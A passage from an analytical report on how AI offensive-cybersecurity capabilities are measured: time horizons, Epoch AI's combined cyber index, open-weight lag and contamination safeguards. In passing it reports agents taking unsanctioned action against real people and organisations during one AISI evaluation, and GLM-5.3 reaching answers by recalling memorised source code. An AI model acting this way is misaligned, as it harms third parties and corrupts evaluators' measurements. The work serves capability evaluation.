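With only ten attempts each, AISI's range results alone wouldn't establish that the later checkpoint was stronger. The evidence for a large lead over GPT-5.5 comes more from ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Resolving the disagreement required knowing which checkpoint each tester had used.

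Models can also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores at launch. When system cards disagree, Epoch AI uses the most recent score. This is sensible for measuring the current model, but if the model has improved since launch, plotting the new score at the original release date makes progress look slower than it was.

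### Scaffolds, tools and safeguards

A better scaffold can raise a score without any change to the model, as happened when GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex software on ExploitBench. Private trends can include many such changes. The trend lines in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* combine results from different model generations and different scaffolds. Success on Irregular's hard tasks rose from near zero to roughly 60%. That rise seems too large for scaffolding alone to explain, but outsiders can't tell how much scaffolding contributed.

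OpenAI changed the set-up of its CTF test, a filtered subset of the public NYU CTF Bench, between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI treats the versions before and after the change as two separate tests, so that the effect of the new set-up isn't mistaken for progress.

Tool access also affects results. XBOW found that taking away Mythos Preview's access to a running copy of the target hurt its performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Two tests that use the same flaws could therefore give different results if only one lets the agent try its attack on a running target.

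Safeguards can make an even larger difference. In Kassianik and colleagues' first Cybench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. The comparison wasn't controlled, and something besides the refusals may have changed, because Sol's defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% over the same period. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its ability to solve the tasks.

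Scores measured without safeguards can overstate what an ordinary customer would get from the product. According to noze, OpenAI's highest cyber scores for GPT-6 Astra were measured this way.

### Run two series

Evaluators should therefore run two series and keep them separate, one under fixed conditions and one at best effort.

In the fixed-condition series, every model gets the same tasks, scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts, with safeguards either on for all models or off for all. If any of these has to change, the evaluator reruns some older models under the new conditions. This is the series to use for measuring how fast models are improving.

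In the best-effort series, the evaluator turns off the safeguards, picks the scaffold that suits the model and raises the budget until the score stops rising or the money runs out. The result better indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the evaluator should report it with the budget, the value of k and the exact checkpoint.

Evaluators can use several fixed budgets instead of a single low one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, and AISI now tests at several. Each budget doesn't need a separate run, because the record of a 50-million-token attempt also shows whether the agent had succeeded by 2.5 million. Kassianik and colleagues applied their $0.80 limit this way, after the runs had finished. Their agents didn't know their cost budgets, which matters because an agent that knows it is running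 short may work differently.

The best-effort series is a poor guide to the rate of progress, since its scores also rise when evaluators improve their methods or spend more. Rerunning one older model with each new method would show how much of an increase came from the method.

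## How scores become a trend: time horizons

Even under fixed conditions, a success rate is an awkward measure of long-term progress. It can't rise above 100%, and "60% of the tasks" means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. A time horizon avoids both problems by converting scores into the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering. AISI and Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, have applied it to hacking.

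Time horizons measure the length of a task by how long it takes a human. GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds at a cost of $1.73, as Crosley (2026) recounts in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. The task still counts as a 12-hour task because an expert needed roughly that long.

### From human times to a doubling time

Evaluators first give each task a length, ideally by timing experts on it. They then run the model on every task and fit a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20. A logistic curve is the usual choice:

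ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = s × (ln h − ln t)

or, rearranged:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fitted h and s are the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% horizon. The steepness, s, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

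At 80% success, p ÷ (1 − p) is 4, which gives:

80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1 ÷ s)

Suppose the fit for an imagined model gives h = 64 minutes and s = 1. Its chances are then:

| Task length in human time | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. With a steeper curve (s = 2) and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes.

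To get a trend, evaluators take the models that were the best available at the time of their release and fit an exponential to their horizons:

H(d) = H₀ × 2^(d ÷ D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. If the 80% horizon rises from 16 to 64 minutes in 10 months, it has doubled twice, so D is 5 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ D) per year. With more than two models, the evaluator fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

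### AISI's doubling times

AISI calculates its cyber time horizons from its private narrow suite, using an 80% success threshold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies only to AISI's test set-up and to tasks similar to those in its suite.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
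| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026, covering models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| The February estimate with any one model left out | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 7.6 to 5.3 times |

The difference between the November and February estimates compounds quickly. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the November rate and about 34 hours at the February rate. A few months of new results nearly halved the estimated doubling time, which is a reason not to project either rate very far.

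The last row shows that no single model was responsible for the February trend. This check doesn't test the human times or the choice of tasks, which stay the same whichever model AISI leaves out.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. They are unlikely to be just a quirk of AISI's suite, because Mythos Preview is also about 7 months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests, and GPT-5.5 is 2–3 months ahead.

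### Why there is no upper bound

The suite can't show how far above the trend the two models are, because even with the token cap they almost never failed its six tasks of eight hours or more.

For example, suppose a model attempts six 10-hour tasks once each and passes them all. With s = 1 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the chance of this result would be less than 2%. The chance rises to 26% for a horizon of 40 hours, 56% for 100 hours and 86% for 400 hours. The results therefore make short horizons implausible but set no upper bound, which would require tasks that the model fails.

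AISI estimates its margins of error by drawing tasks and runs at random from its results 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. Draws with almost no failures on long tasks can give extremely long horizons. The Decoder describes a chart of AISI's estimates whose scale runs to four days, but the longest task in the suite is 12 hours, so any estimate above that is extrapolated.

Removing the token cap makes the problem worse. AISI says that success rates become so high that it can't calculate a horizon. If a model does as well on long tasks as on short ones, the fitted curve doesn't slope downwards, so it never crosses 80%.

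The token cap therefore keeps the measurement possible but understates both the horizons and their growth. In a later AISI analysis, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The trend also became about 60% steeper, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91.

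The slower of those rates is still much faster than one doubling every 4.7 months, although both estimates use the 2.5-million-token cap. The two analyses must differ in something besides the budget, perhaps the models or the success level. The 60% difference is more useful than the doubling times themselves because it compares the two budgets within one analysis.

### How errors in human times affect the trend

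AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks, but it has only a few timings for the six longest, which matter most for the newest models.

If every listed human time were too long by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time is wrong only if the factor grows or shrinks with task length. For example, if doubling the time AISI lists for a task meant that the task really took only 1.74 times as long, the true doubling time would be about 5.9 months instead of 4.7.

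Estimates of expert time can easily have large errors for long tasks. AISI once estimated that its range "The Last Ones" would take an expert 14 hours, but gave a figure of about 20 in later posts. AISI doesn't use its ranges to calculate horizons, but on a horizon chart a difference that size would equal more than two months of progress at the February rate.

Future results may also be less comparable with past ones. According to Crosley, AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber evaluation. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and said on 1 October that it was resuming most evaluation work. It has turned off internet access for its agents in cyber tests, which could make later progress look slower unless AISI reruns the older models without it.

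### Lyptus Research's open series

Lyptus's study grew out of work by Sean Peters, a software engineer. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters applied METR's method to five benchmarks, whose tasks he estimated would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. He found that time horizons doubled about every 5 months and that the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes.

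In a follow-up, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledged that in this version each model had made only one attempt per task, that he had relied heavily on AI help to estimate the human times, and that all the longer tasks came from CTFs. He also agreed with a commenter that Cybench's first-solve times are shorter than a typical expert would need. He had used those times as the main guide for his other CTF estimates, so they may have made his horizons too short.

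The choice of humans can greatly affect the measured time horizon. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a live competition in March 2025, in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one task. It found that AI could solve tasks that took a median participant about an hour. That is ten times Peters' figure from a few months later, though the tasks and agents also differed.

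Lyptus then repeated the study with help from ten security professionals. According to Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research Software Engineering*, the work cost about $70,000, including roughly $10,000 for the experts. The recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered tasks matched to each person's skills. Matching tasks this way is a sensible way to measure how long a specialist needs, but generalists would probably take longer, so using them would give longer horizons.

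Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 452*, reports that the new study has 291 tasks and uses seven benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, so its long tasks no longer come only from CTFs. Time horizons double every 9.8 months for the best models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those since 2024, which means they grow by factors of 2.3 and 4.3 a year. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 are above both trend lines, with 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

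These horizons are far longer than the original ones, and progress alone doesn't explain the change. If horizons doubled every 5.7 months, a horizon of 3.2 hours implies roughly an hour for the best models eight months earlier, in mid-2025, which is about ten times Peters' first estimate. Lyptus's estimate of the growth rate has been much more stable than its estimate of horizon length, with the doubling time changing only from about 5 months to 5.7.

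Lyptus's horizons also depend on the token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, suggests that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, 10.5 hours is somewhat too high, because the model retried its failures but kept its lucky successes.

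### What outsiders can recompute

Lyptus has put its data on GitHub and Hugging Face, so anyone can remove a benchmark, change the human times or choose a different starting date and see how the trend changes. With AISI's series, outsiders can do little more than read the horizons off the chart and refit the trend to them.

| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success level | 80% | 50% |
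| Token budget per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Newest leading models | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both left out of the 4.7-month fit | GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 |
| Can outsiders inspect the task lengths? | Only in summary | Yes |
| Can they refit the success curves? | No | Yes |
| Can they add a new model? | No | Yes, by running the tasks |
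| Can they refit the exponential? | Roughly, from the chart | Yes |

Other researchers have reused Lyptus's human times. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, took 127 short tasks from Lyptus's study, in which the model has to write a command from a description of a security task. Real timings exist for 36 of the 127, so this open set has a smaller share of timed tasks than AISI's private one. When a task had timings from several people, the researchers used the geometric mean, which suits a scale that counts in doublings. For example, the geometric mean of 1 minute and 4 minutes is 2 minutes.

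Public tasks can end up in training data, and contamination that grows from model to model would make the measured doubling time too short. AISI's hidden tasks reduce that risk, but outsiders can't check their lengths or look for faults in them. The two series are vulnerable to different errors and still give broadly similar doubling times, so together they make a doubling time of around half a year or less since 2024 more credible than either would alone.

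This comparison can still be valid even though the success levels differ. If the curve is equally steep for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both levels.

The Lyptus study provides no evidence on whether a faster trend began in April 2026, because it predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Researchers could run both models on its tasks, but access to Mythos Preview is restricted, and several of the benchmarks are close to saturation.

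AISI also calculates an 80% doubling time from METR's software results: 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. This makes it less likely that AISI's cyber trend comes from an odd choice of hacking tasks. It doesn't show whether the cyber horizons are the right length, and both trends rely on models from the same developers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

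The best hacking models have all been closed, so outsiders can use them only through services the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The lag between closed and open models therefore indicates how long defenders have before today's best hacking abilities become available without controls.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers.

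| Open model | Lag on 70 narrow tasks | Lag on "The Last Ones" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (similar to Opus 4.6) | Just under 7 months (similar to Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months (similar to Opus 4.5) | Over 7 months (worse than Sonnet 4.5) |

AISI puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But that range doesn't seem to cover DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on "The Last Ones", where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best hacking models even then.

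Open models may trail further on the range because it requires long planning as well as hacking skill. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track during a long task. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The open models' true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get their best performance.

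The lag was similar on Lyptus's public tasks, where GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, was 5.7 months behind. A lag in months also implies a ratio of horizons. If the frontier's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that trails by 4 months has about 55% of that horizon, and one that trails by 7 months has about 36%. When the frontier advances faster, the same lag means a larger difference in ability.

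AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Crosley collects some evidence that has appeared since. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after a closed model first completed it. The lag is probably longer than three months, because Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Measured by average steps, the lag is about five months.

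GLM-5.3, whose developer released the weights at the end of August, is stronger. CAISI put it about four months behind the best US models on CAISI's combined measure. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. So in under five months, an open model roughly matched April's restricted model at writing exploits. Crosley found no published result for GLM-5.3 on "The Last Ones", where earlier open models had trailed by more.

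## Combining public and private results in one measure

Comparing models such as GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is hard because few models have taken the same tests and the tests vary in difficulty. Epoch AI has a statistical method for placing models on one scale despite these differences. In June 2026 it applied the method to about fifteen public and private cyber tests and called the result the Cyber-ECI, after its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

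### How the index works

The method comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, every model has an ability, every test has a difficulty and a slope, and a logistic curve connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Time horizons use the same curve, with difficulty based on how long tasks take humans. The combined measure estimates difficulty only from scores, so a test counts as hard if models that do well on other tests do badly on it.

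The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. At a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80%, and at 0.08 it needs about 35. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off this creates for test builders. Tasks of nearly equal difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability. Tasks that vary widely in difficulty cover a wider range but leave few tasks at each level, which makes the results noisier.

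Only the differences between models' ability scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two.

The method works even if most models lack scores on most tests, but it needs some models with scores on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

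### An invented example with two linking models

Suppose an old public test has a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.1, arbitrary values that fix the scale. A newer private test has 40 harder tasks, and models B and C have taken both.

| Model | Old public test | New private test | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 27% | Not run | 90 |
| B | 73% | 5% (2 of 40) | 110 |
| C | 88% | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 120 |
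| D | Not run | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 149 |

Turning the curve around gives a model's ability from its score:

ability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

This puts A at 90, B at 110 and C at 120 on the old test. B and C can then be used to calibrate the private test, where ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) is −2.94 for B and −1.95 for C. It rises by about 1 over 10 points of ability, so the private test's slope is also about 0.1. C is about 19 points below the ability needed to score 50%, so the test's difficulty is about 139. D's score puts D 10 points above that, at 149.

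Model D would score about 99% on the old test, and a model 10 points weaker would score 98%. On the private test, they would score 72.5% and about 50%. The old test is saturated for models this strong, so it would barely distinguish them.

Suppose B and C had never taken the private test. D's score would still show that D's ability is above that test's difficulty, but nothing would show how hard the test is compared with the old one. D could be far stronger than C or weaker than A, and both would fit the data equally well. Fitting software may still produce an estimate of D's ability. The version that Ho and colleagues used includes a small penalty for values far from zero, so its estimate for D would come from the penalty and not from any evidence.

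One model that has taken both tests isn't enough to link them either, because the new test's difficulty and slope are both unknown. If only B had taken both tests, a slope of 0.1 would put D at 149 and a slope of 0.2 would put it at 130.

Even with two linking models, the estimate can be fragile. If B had solved 3 of the 40 private tasks instead of 2, D's estimated ability would rise from 149 to 171. B and C both score near the bottom of the private test, where a single task changes the fitted curve a lot. A good linking model scores in the middle range on both tests.

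According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarizes Anthropic's own account, the company applies the ECI method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines these with Epoch AI's public data. Too few results connect the two sets for scores on Anthropic's internal index to be directly comparable with public ones.

### What the Cyber-ECI found

The tests used in the June 2026 version included CTI-REALM and NL2Bash. CTI-REALM has a model write rules for detecting attacks, and was the only test explicitly about defence. NL2Bash tests whether a model can turn plain English into shell commands.

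| Kind of test | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| Public benchmarks | Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, InterCode-CTF, NL2Bash, Microsoft's CTI-REALM |
| Public material, with scores from one developer | OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, OpenAI's CTF test, Anthropic's SCONE-Bench |
| Private evaluations | AISI's narrow suite, AISI's two ranges, CyScenarioBench, OpenAI's ranges, XBOW's web test |

Epoch AI compared each model's score with a straight-line trend since early 2025. If the trend rises by one point a month, for example, a model 7 points above the line is 7 months ahead. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2–3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

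Both models were therefore probably above trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the gap could be much smaller than the difference between the central estimates.

The index can detect one-off jumps like this, but it can't show whether hacking ability has grown faster than, say, mathematical ability over several years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes every subject index rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

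A jump also doesn't establish a faster trend. Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated data in which progress was steady. The method wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### Why GPT-5.5 had looked equal to Mythos Preview

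In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" and had done better on a range of CTF tasks. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, so the result seemed to show that Anthropic's lead had disappeared within weeks.

The explanation is partly that AISI had tested the early checkpoint, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and partly saturation. At a slope of 0.1, a model with a 10-point lead in ability should score 98% where the weaker one scores 95%, but about 40% where the weaker one scores 20%. Faulty tasks or luck can easily produce a 3-point gap, especially on a test with a ceiling below 100%, but a 20-point gap is much harder to explain that way.

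Several of the tests first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, and Mythos Preview's lead became clear only on the harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit writing. Epoch AI thought it less clear how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws than at writing exploits. On Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's figures don't include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they can't be used to compare it with Mythos Preview.

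### How much the result depends on private scores

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. Outsiders can inspect the tasks in ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but they have to trust AISI for the ranges and Anthropic for SCONE-Bench.

The SCONE-Bench score is the least well supported of these. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview exploited "every vulnerability tested", and Epoch AI entered this as 100%. It is unclear from this phrase whether Anthropic tested all 405 contracts or allowed eight attempts at each, as it did for earlier models.

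Missing private data can also count against a model. Epoch AI scores AISI's ranges by the average number of steps completed. AISI hadn't published that figure for Mythos Preview's solves of "Cooling Tower", so Epoch AI left them out.

Epoch AI's June analysis has no version that uses only public tests, but outsiders could probably make one. The *Overview* links to the code for the general index, and the processed scores behind the current Cyber-ECI are available as a spreadsheet. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both have results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which meets Epoch AI's minimum of two tests per model.

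Mythos Preview would almost certainly still come out ahead, since it leads on both. The 7-month estimate is less certain because it would depend mainly on two new tests of exploit writing, both of which use flaws in V8. Ho and colleagues also think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new tests, because few models have done well on them yet. An index that overestimates a test's difficulty will tend to overrate the first model that scores well on it.

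Computing separate public-only and private-only indexes and comparing them would be more informative. If both put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead, the private scores would have independent support. If they differed, further work would be needed to determine whether the cause was contamination, test conditions or a difference in the skills covered. A public-only index may already be much less useful for the newest models, because OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench would leave ExploitGym as the main public test where scores can still rise.

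### Irregular's private tasks in 2025

Private tests can show a change before suitable public tests exist. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". This result became public in April 2026, a month before ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

In late 2025, Irregular similarly presented public Cybench scores alongside results from its private Atomic Tasks, and reported that frontier models had begun to solve much harder problems. The best Cybench score had risen from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Success on the easy and medium private tasks had risen steadily for 18 months. Success on the hard ones, which can involve combining several flaws or working out an undocumented network protocol, stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn.

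Cybench scores also rose sharply in the second half of 2025, so the private tasks added information about how difficult a problem models could solve, but gave no advance warning of the rise. An 82% score on old competition puzzles could have come partly from leaked solutions, and it left little room to measure further progress. Public tests that required models to write full exploits for hundreds of real flaws came about half a year later.

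Both the public and private results have weaknesses. Irregular's chart uses Cybench scores in which some older models' results were lowered to correct for contamination. If the newer models' scores needed the same correction and didn't get it, the chart overstates how fast public scores rose. The private curves mix scaffolds and average the results of several of the best models available at each date.

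The averaging also prevents anyone from adding these results to an index like the Cyber-ECI. The method needs scores for named models to link the private tasks to other tests those models have taken, so it can't use a figure of 60% for an unnamed group. Irregular could have fixed this by publishing the hard-level scores of even two or three named models.

### Objections to a combined score

Hacking consists of several skills, and a single number doesn't show which ones a model is good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on a coding test and worse on an image test. Performance seems to vary in the same way within hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level on the Cyber-ECI with the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier. Yet on ExploitBench, it roughly matched a closed model less than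 five months old. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 is stronger at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking. The longer lag would then mislead a defender worried about exploits.

Selective reporting is a more serious problem. Suppose a model scores 40% and 20% on two equally hard tests, both with a slope of 0.1. With both scores, the index puts the model about 8.5 points below the tests' difficulty. If the developer publishes only the 40%, the index puts the model about 4 points below, so withholding the lower score raises the model's rating by more than 4 points.

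Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose to report flattering scores. For its general index, it reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. The Cyber-ECI also uses independent leaderboards, but Epoch AI ran none of its fifteen tests itself in June. For OpenAI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, the developer is the only source of scores.

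Epoch AI also had to read several scores off charts, including most of AISI's, but small misreadings usually matter little. On a test with a slope of 0.1, misreading a score of 50% by one percentage point changes the implied ability by only 0.4 points. The same mistake at 97% changes it by 3 or 4 points, but a nearly saturated test has little effect on a model's overall score if the model has also taken harder ones. Interpreting a phrase such as "every vulnerability tested" leaves much more room for error than reading a chart.

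Errors that affect many tests at once are the most worrying, since adding more tests doesn't average them out. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an example. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed the successful runs. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of those runs. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered one and spot the change.

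In some runs the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found, so it doesn't follow that 80% of the successes were undeserved. But Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, and blocking internet access doesn't prevent it. CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test use open-source software, so familiarity with popular code could raise scores on all of them, whether or not the tasks are private.

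Epoch AI's confidence intervals understate the uncertainty if several tests share an error. In the current version, Epoch calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing at random from each model's test results, which treats the tests as independent evidence.

The index counts AISI's narrow suite as four tests, one for each level of difficulty. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar parts roughly doubles its weight without adding information. AISI's split isn't arbitrary, because the levels do differ in difficulty, but it gives one institute's tasks a large influence on the result.

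These objections are good reason not to rely on the figure of 7 months, but they give little reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, since two public tests show that directly.

### Anchor tasks

Epoch AI has to link tests through whichever models happen to have been run on them. Evaluators could plan the links in advance by agreeing on a set of anchor tasks. Each would run these tasks with the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts, alongside its own suite.

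Anchor tasks are most useful when two evaluators can't test the same models. If a government tests an unreleased model and a company tests a different one, neither result helps to calibrate the other. If both models also attempt the same 100 anchor tasks, the evaluators can use the scores on those tasks to calibrate their results. When evaluators have access to the same models, it is simpler for both to test two or three of them and publish the scores.

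The anchor set has to be fairly large. With 40 anchors, the standard error would be as large as Cybench's, which is roughly 3 points of ability at a slope of 0.1. With 100 anchors, it would fall to 2 points. The tasks also need to range from easy to very hard, so that both old and new models score in the middle.

Fixed anchors would also help when a private suite changes. CyScenarioBench had 10 scenarios when GPT-6 Astra was tested on it and 13 when GLM-5.3 was. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, but outsiders can't compare that with Astra's nine out of 10 without knowing which scenarios are in both versions.

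If anchor tasks leak, they distort every comparison that relies on them. Evaluators should share them only with each other and watch for any task that suddenly becomes much easier for new models than its past results predict. If one does, they can refit the index without it and see whether the ranking changes.

### A public half and a sealed half

A benchmark's builders could also create a set of tasks, randomly assign each one to a public or a sealed half, and run every model on both. Outsiders could inspect and rerun the public half, and the sealed half would show whether the public scores had become inflated.

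Old and live hacking competitions were hard to compare because the live tasks may simply have been harder. With random halves, any difference in difficulty is due to chance, and its likely size is easy to calculate. For a model that scores about 50% with one attempt per task, a gap between the halves has to reach the following size to be statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Tasks in each half | Smallest significant gap |
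| --- | --- |
| 20 | 31 percentage points |
| 100 | 14 percentage points |
| 200 | 10 percentage points |
| 500 | 6 percentage points |

Splitting a benchmark as small as Cybench in two would reveal only extreme contamination, while splitting a pool the size of CyberGym's could reveal a fairly modest effect.

A better test also uses an older model whose training ended before the public half came out. Suppose each half has 200 tasks. The older model scores 30% on the public half and 28% on the sealed half, so the public half may be slightly easier. A newer model scores 62% and 45%, a gap of 17 points, which is 15 more than the older model's. That increase is larger than its margin of error of about 13 points, so contamination is a likely explanation. If both models had shown a gap of 17 points, the public half would probably just be easier.

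The evaluator should block internet access on both the public and private halves, or the gap between their scores will include answers the agent looked up during the test. Near saturation, the gap in percentage points shrinks even if contamination doesn't, because the public score has little room to rise. Comparing ability estimates from the two scores reduces this problem, but those estimates are still imprecise when the agent solves almost every task.

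This design detects leaks from the published tasks but can miss contamination that both halves share, so a small gap between their scores doesn't prove that the scores are uncontaminated. If the pool draws on well-known open-source programs, a model may recall the code behind both halves, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests. The sealed half can also leak when evaluators run it on a developer's computers.

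An index should also not count the public and sealed halves of a task pool as separate tests, because that would double the pool's weight. It could use the sealed score to measure progress and keep the public score as a check. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit the index to individual tasks, which would remove the weighting problem. The pool's owner could allow this without revealing any tasks by publishing a table of which models passed each task, with code numbers in place of task names.

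### Releasing private tasks later

The owner of a private suite can publish retired tasks with their solutions and past results. Outsiders can then check whether the tasks worked, the difficulty ratings were reasonable and the grader was fair. They can also rerun the tasks on any older or open-weight model that is still available. In its 2025 assessment, Irregular promised to disclose the full workings of one private challenge. Readers would then see what its tasks look like, but one task that the owner picks is weak evidence about the rest.

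A random selection would be much better evidence. If an owner released 20 randomly chosen tasks and outsiders found no faults, the outsiders could be 95% confident that at most about 14% of the suite's tasks were faulty. The owner would lose less by releasing only the tasks that every model now solves, but those are the easiest tasks and may also be the least likely to contain mistakes.

Replacing only part of the suite at a time would preserve the trend across versions. If the owner retires a quarter of the tasks each year, the remaining three-quarters appear in both the old and new versions and can be used to link their scores.

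Challenges built on unpatched flaws will have to stay private longer than others, because they can't safely be published until the software's maintainers have released a patch and users have had time to install it. Suites like FrontierCyber, which are closest to real attacks, would therefore be among the slowest to become public.

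## Measuring defence, and evidence from real software

Anchor tasks and sealed halves would make a combined index more reliable, but the index would still mostly measure attack, because few tests cover defence.

### Why defence is harder to score

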